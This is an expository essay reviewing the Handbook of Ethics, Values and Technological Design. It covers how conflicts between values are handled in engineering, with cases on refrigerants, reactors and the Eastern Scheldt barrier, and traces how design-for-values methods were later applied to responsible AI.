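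Household refrigerators used a chlorofluorocarbon, CFC-12, until governments banned such substances in the 1990s because they damage the ozone layer. Chemists make these compounds by replacing hydrogen atoms in a hydrocarbon with chlorine or fluorine. Safety conflicted with sustainability because compounds that keep more hydrogen break down sooner in the atmosphere but burn more easily.

**Satisficing**, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means setting a minimum for each value and accepting any option that meets every minimum. In 1987 the engineers McLinden and Didion drew a diagram of possible refrigerants and left blank the area they considered acceptable in toxicity, flammability and atmospheric lifetime. Of the candidates van de Poel compares, only HFC-134a met all the thresholds implied by the diagram.

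The thresholds for toxicity and flammability came from existing safety codes. Van de Poel's chapter reverses the toxicity classes, describing class A refrigerants as toxic and class B as nontoxic. According to *Update on New Refrigerants Designations and Safety Classifications* (2025), a fact sheet from ASHRAE, the American engineering society that issues the standard, class A has lower toxicity and class B higher. A number from 1 to 3 indicates flammability, with 3 the most flammable. Isobutane, which later became a rival to HFC-134a, is classed as A3 in ASHRAE's *Refrigerant Designations*, so the objection to it was its flammability.

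Satisficing sets a minimum threshold for each value, so it does not require values to be measured on a common scale. However, several options may meet every threshold, or none may. The method also rejects a refrigerant just below the safety threshold in favor of one just above it, even if the first is far better for the climate. The result therefore depends on where the thresholds are set. Environmental groups thought the sustainability threshold was too lenient because it allowed HFC-134a, which contributes much more to global warming than the flammable alternatives.

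**Respecification** means reconsidering what the values mean and require. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to build a refrigerator with a flammable coolant, and the German certification body TÜV approved it as safe. Other manufacturers, first in Germany and then elsewhere in Europe, switched to propane and isobutane. The meaning of safety changed from using a coolant that does not burn to keeping the risk of explosion low for the whole refrigerator, which was possible even with a flammable coolant.

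This seems a real improvement, because the original requirement was meant to protect people from fire and explosion, and the new one addresses that danger more directly. Van de Poel's treatment of the seat belt is less convincing. He suggests that if freedom means making one's own responsible choices, and not merely an absence of constraints, a warning noise may support it. Even an automatic belt might be consistent with freedom if the driver endorses the system or the law requiring it. But a driver who doesn't endorse it still can't start the car. Van de Poel himself warns against respecifying a value in a way that seriously weakens it.

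**Innovation** creates new options. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the southwest. Environmentalists and fishermen objected because the estuary would lose much of its wildlife and fishing without salt water and tides. They proposed raising the surrounding dikes, which would probably have been less safe. In 1972 students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a barrier that would normally stay open and close only when a flood threatened.

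To find such options, van de Poel recommends identifying "value dams" and "value flows", a method from VSD. A value dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose because of their values, and a value flow is one that various stakeholders support because of theirs. Complete closure was a value dam for environmental groups, and having no barrier was one for the government agency Rijkswaterstaat. A barrier that could open and close was a value flow.

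The barrier eased the conflict without removing it, since full closure would have been safer and higher dikes would have been better for the estuary. In their 2012 paper on moral overload, van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel counted an innovation as moral progress if it improves on every relevant value. The barrier does not meet that standard when compared with full closure.

### Combining the methods

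Since no method is sufficient alone, van de Poel proposes a sequence of methods for handling conflicts between moral values. It relies on the moral opportunity set, the feasible options that meet the minimum moral obligations attached to every relevant value. If this set is empty, the designer faces a moral dilemma.

1. **Rule out unacceptable options.** Designers identify the moral obligations behind each value, turn them into thresholds and reject whatever falls short. They should use only clear and uncontroversial obligations. A legal limit or company policy is not enough, because it may not be morally desirable.
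2. **Innovate.** If no option has survived, a new one might. If some have, a better one may still be possible.
3. **Choose.** If the set is still empty, designers should ask whether to make the product at all, though careful respecification may help. If it contains several options, van de Poel generally favours direct trade-offs, because every remaining option already meets the moral minimum.

Trade-offs between safety and freedom come after the first step because that step removes the options for which such trade-offs would be taboo. It also allows for the decision to build nothing, which the values hierarchy does not cover.

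The last step is the weakest, because direct trade-offs need the common unit that van de Poel found so hard to supply for freedom. If three or more options remain and the team can only rank them, Arrow's theorem applies again. Van de Poel says that designers may not always have to choose the morally best option, and that an acceptable one may be good enough. A team that accepts this can pick any remaining option without an overall ranking. But it then makes most of its moral judgments when it sets the thresholds, and the procedure gives little help when people disagree about those.

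### Reactors, crops and weapons

Three of the handbook's chapters on particular fields show how difficult this can be. In the chapter on nuclear technology, Behnam Taebi and J. L. Kloosterman scored three future reactor designs on four values. van de Poel, Taebi and de Wildt (2020), in *Engineering and Social Responsibility*, reproduce the scores:

| Value | Pebble-bed reactor | Gas-cooled fast reactor | Molten salt reactor |
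|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | ++ | − | + |
| Security | + | − | − |
| Sustainability | − | + | ++ |
| Economic viability | + | 0 | − |

The pebble-bed reactor is best on three values and worst on the fourth. Its core cannot get hot enough to melt, and its coated fuel makes it hard to extract plutonium for weapons. The difficulty is deciding whether three advantages outweigh one serious disadvantage. Arrow's theorem is not the obstacle, because choosing by a majority of values would select this reactor without any cycle.

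Some of van de Poel's methods don't single out a reactor. Even if the symbols mean the same for every value, maximin produces a three-way tie, because each reactor's lowest score is a single minus. A threshold that excludes any minus rejects all three, and one that allows a single minus accepts them all. Respecifying the values could change the scores. "Sustainability" here means mainly that the fuel supply will last, and a team more concerned with waste or carbon dioxide might score the reactors differently.

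Priorities may also change before a reactor opens, because getting from a proposal to an operating plant typically takes several decades. Van de Poel and colleagues therefore suggest modular designs, whose parts operators could replace as values change.

Van den Belt had found no deliberate design for values in agricultural biotechnology by 2015. The difficulty there lies in the second step, innovation. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute's summary of his chapter, many desirable traits, such as drought tolerance, depend on numerous genes, so engineers cannot add them by inserting just one or two. Successful designs may also stop working, because insects become immune to insect-resistant crops and weeds stop responding to herbicides. A crop could therefore meet every threshold when first planted but fail some of them years later. Van den Belt expected synthetic biology, which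 aims to make organisms easier to engineer, to improve the prospects, but its practitioners disagreed about whether they could master biological complexity.

The purpose of non-lethal weapons sets thresholds for their design. According to Royakkers and Orbons, the effect must be strong enough to make people comply but not so strong that it kills or seriously injures them. Designers can aim for the range between these limits, but the counteraction in the field that Royakkers and Orbons point out begins only after van de Poel's procedure ends.

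## The chapters on computing and their use in responsible AI

The handbook has two chapters on computing. The one on software development addresses the problem that owners keep changing software after its release, unlike a reactor or a dike. A team that has worked out what privacy requires of a website may have to do so again when the law changes, and the programmers who update the site may never have met its original designers.

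### Recording the reasons behind software

The other chapter, Huldtgren's *Design for Values in ICT* (2015), surveys approaches to studying values in computing and practical methods for bringing them into design. Huldtgren describes how computing spread within a few decades from trained experts at work to people of every skill level, and came to affect even people who do not use it. Some worries now associated with AI already appear in the work she cites, including a 1996 paper by Friedman and Nissenbaum on bias in computer systems and a 2013 paper by Bozdag and van de Poel on designing online news recommenders for diversity.

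*Design for values in software development* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Tan, 2015) observes that organizations increasingly build software by combining services, some of them from other providers, into larger systems. These systems have to comply with legal norms and with wider social values, such as care for the environment, but no existing development method handled values explicitly. A related abstract, *Social Responsibility in System Design* (Aldewereld and Dignum), explains that when designers leave values such as integrity, security or fairness implicit, the finished software may conflict with them even though nobody decided that it should.

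The chapter proposes a framework named Value-Sensitive Software Development, in which developers restate values in a formal language and record how the values, the domain and the software are related. For example, an online shop might delete customers' addresses after two years because of a privacy law. If the code contains only the two-year limit, a later programmer can't tell whether it is there to obey the law or to save storage. A record linking the rule to the law and to privacy would explain the limit and help the programmer see what to change if the legal limit drops to one year.

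Aldewereld and colleagues promise that such records will make software easier to maintain, which gives a company a reason to keep them even if it has little interest in ethics. But the records help only as long as programmers update them along with the code.

### Design for values as the start of responsible AI

Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote the chapter, applied the approach to AI in *Responsible Autonomy* (2017). She argues that responsible AI, meaning AI developed under explicit ethical requirements with people answerable for the result, starts with a design process that makes decisions explicit. In her view, developers should identify society's values, decide who or what will make moral decisions, and link the values to formal requirements.

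The question of who makes moral decisions hardly arises for a refrigerator, but it does for a machine that acts on its own. Dignum considers four answers:

- A person stays in control, for example by supervising an autopilot.
- The surroundings constrain the machine so that it never faces a dilemma. On a smart highway, for instance, the road infrastructure controls the vehicles.
- The machine reasons about the moral consequences of its actions.
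- The machine chooses at random, on the view that nobody should deliberately choose between two wrongs.

The decisions of a car that reasons for itself depend heavily on how its designers rank values. A car that puts pleasure first might protect its passenger, while one that puts benevolence first might protect a pedestrian. Dignum warns against settling the ranking by popular vote alone, because what a society accepts may not be morally acceptable. She is more optimistic than the handbook about conflicts between values. She writes that value sensitive design lets engineers combine conflicting values in a "win-win situation", whereas even van de Poel's best example, the Eastern Scheldt barrier, was a compromise.

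### A glass box around a black box

Two years later, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden considered systems that outsiders cannot inspect, either because the technology is hard to explain or because the owner keeps it secret. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes checking only the inputs and outputs of such a system.

Their method has two stages. In the interpretation stage, designers and stakeholders build a values hierarchy whose requirements mention only the system's inputs and outputs. They write each link in the hierarchy as a statement of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the observation stage, someone checks whether the system meets the requirements by monitoring it, simulating it or formally proving that it does.

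The worked example is a system that decides on mortgages. These are three of the norms, with the information that a monitor would need:

| Value | Norm | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The bank asks only for data that the tax agency also receives | The data entered for each applicant |
| Fairness between bank and customer | The bank grants a mortgage if the payments are below 30% of expected income | One applicant's income, payments and decision |
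| Fairness between customers | Applicants in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within $100 of each other, get the same decision on loans within $5,000 of each other | Decisions on many applicants |

Suppose an applicant expects to earn $4,000 a month and the loan payments would be $1,100, or 27.5% of that income. If the system refuses the loan, it has broken the second norm, and the monitor can report this without knowing how the system reached its decision. If the payments were $1,400, or 35%, the system could grant or refuse the loan, because the norm applies only to applicants below the limit.

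The third norm shows how hard it is to build a good box. Imagine a row of applicants of the same age who want the same mortgage and earn $4,000, $3,900, $3,800 and so on. Each must get the same decision as the next, so if the first gets the mortgage, they all do, however little the last one earns. Aler Tubella and colleagues argue that writing the norms down lets people see and dispute the choices behind them, and this flaw is easy to find because the norm is written down. They do not defend these particular figures, and they point out that defining "similar" by income over ten years instead of one would favour people with permanent jobs.

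The limits also have to suit changing conditions. If a mortgage rate may not exceed 1.5 times the central bank's rate, lenders can charge up to 6% when the central bank's rate is 4%, but no interest when it is zero. A cap set two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this, but may be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

A system that stays inside the box meets the norms, but whether it is fair still depends on how well the norms express fairness, which is the validation problem again. The paper left technical implementations and a formal language for the requirements to later work.

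### Human rights at the top of the hierarchy

In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) say they share this vision of applying design for values to AI, but they are wary of formulas. They cite Selbst and colleagues, who argue that fairness depends on procedure and context, that people can contest it, and that mathematics cannot settle what it means. On that view, a 30% threshold is at best a provisional answer. Aizenberg and van den Hoven's roadmap therefore focuses on who takes part in translating values into requirements.

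The highest values come from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. Human dignity is at the top, and freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life support it. The values below these are more familiar from AI ethics: privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and safety. One value can support several others. Privacy, for example, supports both freedom and equality, because people who know personal details about someone may treat that person unfairly.

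From there, stakeholders work out the requirements, which depend on the context. They might interpret privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. Informed consent could require people to opt in explicitly, and confidentiality could require encryption that lets computers process data without decrypting it.

An analysis that starts from dignity includes harms that a list of technical properties could miss. If employees cannot contest an algorithm that scores their performance, they have to conform to the definition of a good employee built into it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven conclude that such a system must provide reasons that people can understand and a way to challenge them. The employees should help decide what counts as an adequate reason.

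Designers should also ask what an activity is for before they automate it. For example, a university could use an algorithm to match courses to students' grades and specializations. But human advisers also reassure anxious students and draw out interests they had not considered, which the university would lose if it automated the whole task.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven use the Charter to answer whose values count. They chose it because it is the most widely shared and institutionalized set of values among the member states, and they accept that other societies might choose differently. But people who agree on dignity can still disagree about every norm below it. The roadmap also leaves open who selects the stakeholders, how to tell whether they agree, and whether an outside body should certify the process. Aizenberg and van den Hoven proposed case studies as the next step.

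Their roadmap allows designers to decide to build nothing. If no version of a system meets the important norms, the hierarchy shows which rights the system would violate, and they say designers should then recognize that introducing AI would be harmful.

### Systems that lose their values

Also in 2020, van de Poel asked when an AI system can be said to embody a value. He distinguished the values designers intend, those a system embodies and those its use realizes. A system embodies a value if it was designed for that value and, as a result, its proper use promotes or respects the value. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it fails to deliver what its designers intended. A bread knife does not embody killing, although someone can kill with it.

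A recommender system that traps people in echo chambers is a harder case. Its designers never intended this, so on van de Poel's account the system does not embody the harm, however regularly it occurs. He replies that once designers know of a systematic harm, they have an obligation to redesign the system for the opposite value. That seems right about the designers' responsibility, but it is odd for an account of the values in a technology to imply that two identical systems could embody different values if their designers had different intentions.

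The account is more useful for explaining how a value can disappear. An AI system that adapts to its surroundings may stop promoting a value that its designers built in. Van de Poel says it then "disembodies" the value. He suggests preventing the system from changing some of the rules in its code, and ensuring that people can monitor and redesign it.

*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary tax office that wants an unbiased algorithm to pick out tax returns that may be fraudulent. The designers can leave out ethnicity, along with postal codes, which may reveal it. The algorithm may still learn bias from unrepresentative data or from the prejudiced decisions of the officials it imitates. Even if the designers remove these sources too, the algorithm may come to behave as though it followed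 a biased rule that nobody wrote and that is hard to detect by inspecting the algorithm.

A requirement that designers check once, before release, cannot rule this out. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore propose three changes to value sensitive design:

- Designers use a set of seven principles for socially beneficial AI as norms in the values hierarchy. One of these is to introduce a system gradually and keep testing it.
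- They distinguish values that the system must respect from those it should promote, and take the latter from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.
- They continue the process over the system's whole life, monitoring its effects and redesigning it when necessary.

The tax office could also train the algorithm to optimize for both fairness and fraud detection, but it would then have to choose a measure of fairness. Officials who monitor the algorithm must choose one too, because they can't notice a loss of fairness without it.

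### From proposals to tests

Later work put more emphasis on measurement. *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024) addresses a criticism by Sadek and colleagues that value sensitive design cannot adequately assess whether AI systems realize the intended values. It presents a method for designing AI that promotes wellbeing. Designers study the context, decide how to measure wellbeing, and then create and implement a design to improve it. They measure throughout so that they can correct the design.

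To test the method, they had novice designers apply it in several case studies and then had experts rate the resulting concepts. The experts gave moderately high ratings for feasibility, desirability and how plausibly the concepts would improve wellbeing. The method was tested more than the earlier proposals, but an expert's opinion that a concept could plausibly help is weaker evidence than a measured improvement among users.

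Other projects are at an earlier stage. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* applies value sensitive design to the use of adversarial machine learning in elections. An earlier paper by Auliya and colleagues analysed the concepts of democracy and privacy. This one reports the empirical investigation, which explores what stakeholders think of possible technologies. The technical investigation would come next.

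Language models pose a further difficulty because specification depends on context, and people use the same model to write software, discuss an illness or draft a complaint. *Values in the Wild* (2025) therefore examines the values that models express in use. It uses language models to extract values from real conversations, and identifies 3,307 distinct AI values, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, along with 2,483 human ones. The values the AI expressed depended heavily on those the users expressed, so a model's realized values can vary even if it does not learn after release.

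This is the kind of monitoring van de Poel had asked for, on a large scale. But using one model to label the values in another's answers requires the second-order judgment Kroes and van de Poel described, because someone has to decide what counts as an expression of transparency.

A model may also endorse a value without acting on it. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) tests this with 23 language models. The models choose the five most important of 12 values in AI ethics, rate values in four contexts and decide between values that may conflict during development. The study compares their answers with those of the US population and of AI practitioners. In a practical task, the models then rank requirements for a piece of software, which tests whether their stated preferences carry over to requirements.

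Some researchers want to change how developers choose the values. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) objects to alignment methods that assume broadly applicable or universal values for language models. It treats models as designed artefacts within larger social and technical systems, much as van de Poel does, and involves editors in deciding how a model should present knowledge. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) also proposes a participatory approach. Participatory approaches suit a tool for a particular profession better than a general-purpose assistant, whose stakeholders include almost everyone.

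Participation is also more complicated if the technology influences the participants. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus. A team that asks users about their values just after they use a model might therefore base the model's design on priorities that the model itself has shifted.

### How much of this comes from the handbook?

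The glass-box paper cites "Aldewereld et al., 2014" for the activities that design for values requires in AI. Its bibliography entry matches the handbook's software chapter in authors, title and publisher. However, the entry doesn't name the book, and it gives the pages as 1–12, while the printed chapter is on pages 831–846. The handbook's entries appeared online from 2014, so the reference is almost certainly to the online version of the chapter.

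The chapter is only one of the paper's sources. The "counts as" statements come from the philosopher John Searle and from earlier work on formal norms, and the link from requirements back to values comes from van de Poel's 2013 paper on the values hierarchy. Dignum had listed nearly the same activities in 2017 without citing the handbook, to which she had contributed. She credited Friedman, van den Hoven's 2005 work and van de Poel's 2013 paper.

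Aizenberg and van den Hoven draw on the book more clearly. They cite it for the term "design for values" and use its chapters on value sensitive design and participatory design, including the participatory design chapter's advice to notice when participants fall silent. Van de Poel's 2020 paper draws on Maarten Franssen's chapter for the point that human operators work inside a system while also judging it from outside. But each of these papers has an author who edited the handbook or wrote for it, so they are better evidence that a research programme continued than that the book persuaded outsiders.

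Among more recent papers, *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites Kroes and van de Poel's chapter on defining and measuring values, while *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) cites several of the core works on value sensitive design. An April 2024 copy of Springer's page for Huldtgren's chapter showed 6,328 accesses and one citation. Such counts can be incomplete, but these suggest that the chapter had many more readers than citations.

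Aizenberg and van den Hoven offer their roadmap as a way to carry out what the European Commission's expert group on AI had called for, and Umbrello and van de Poel take their higher-level values from the same group. The group's guidelines influenced the design method in both papers, but neither paper shows that the handbook shaped official guidance on AI.
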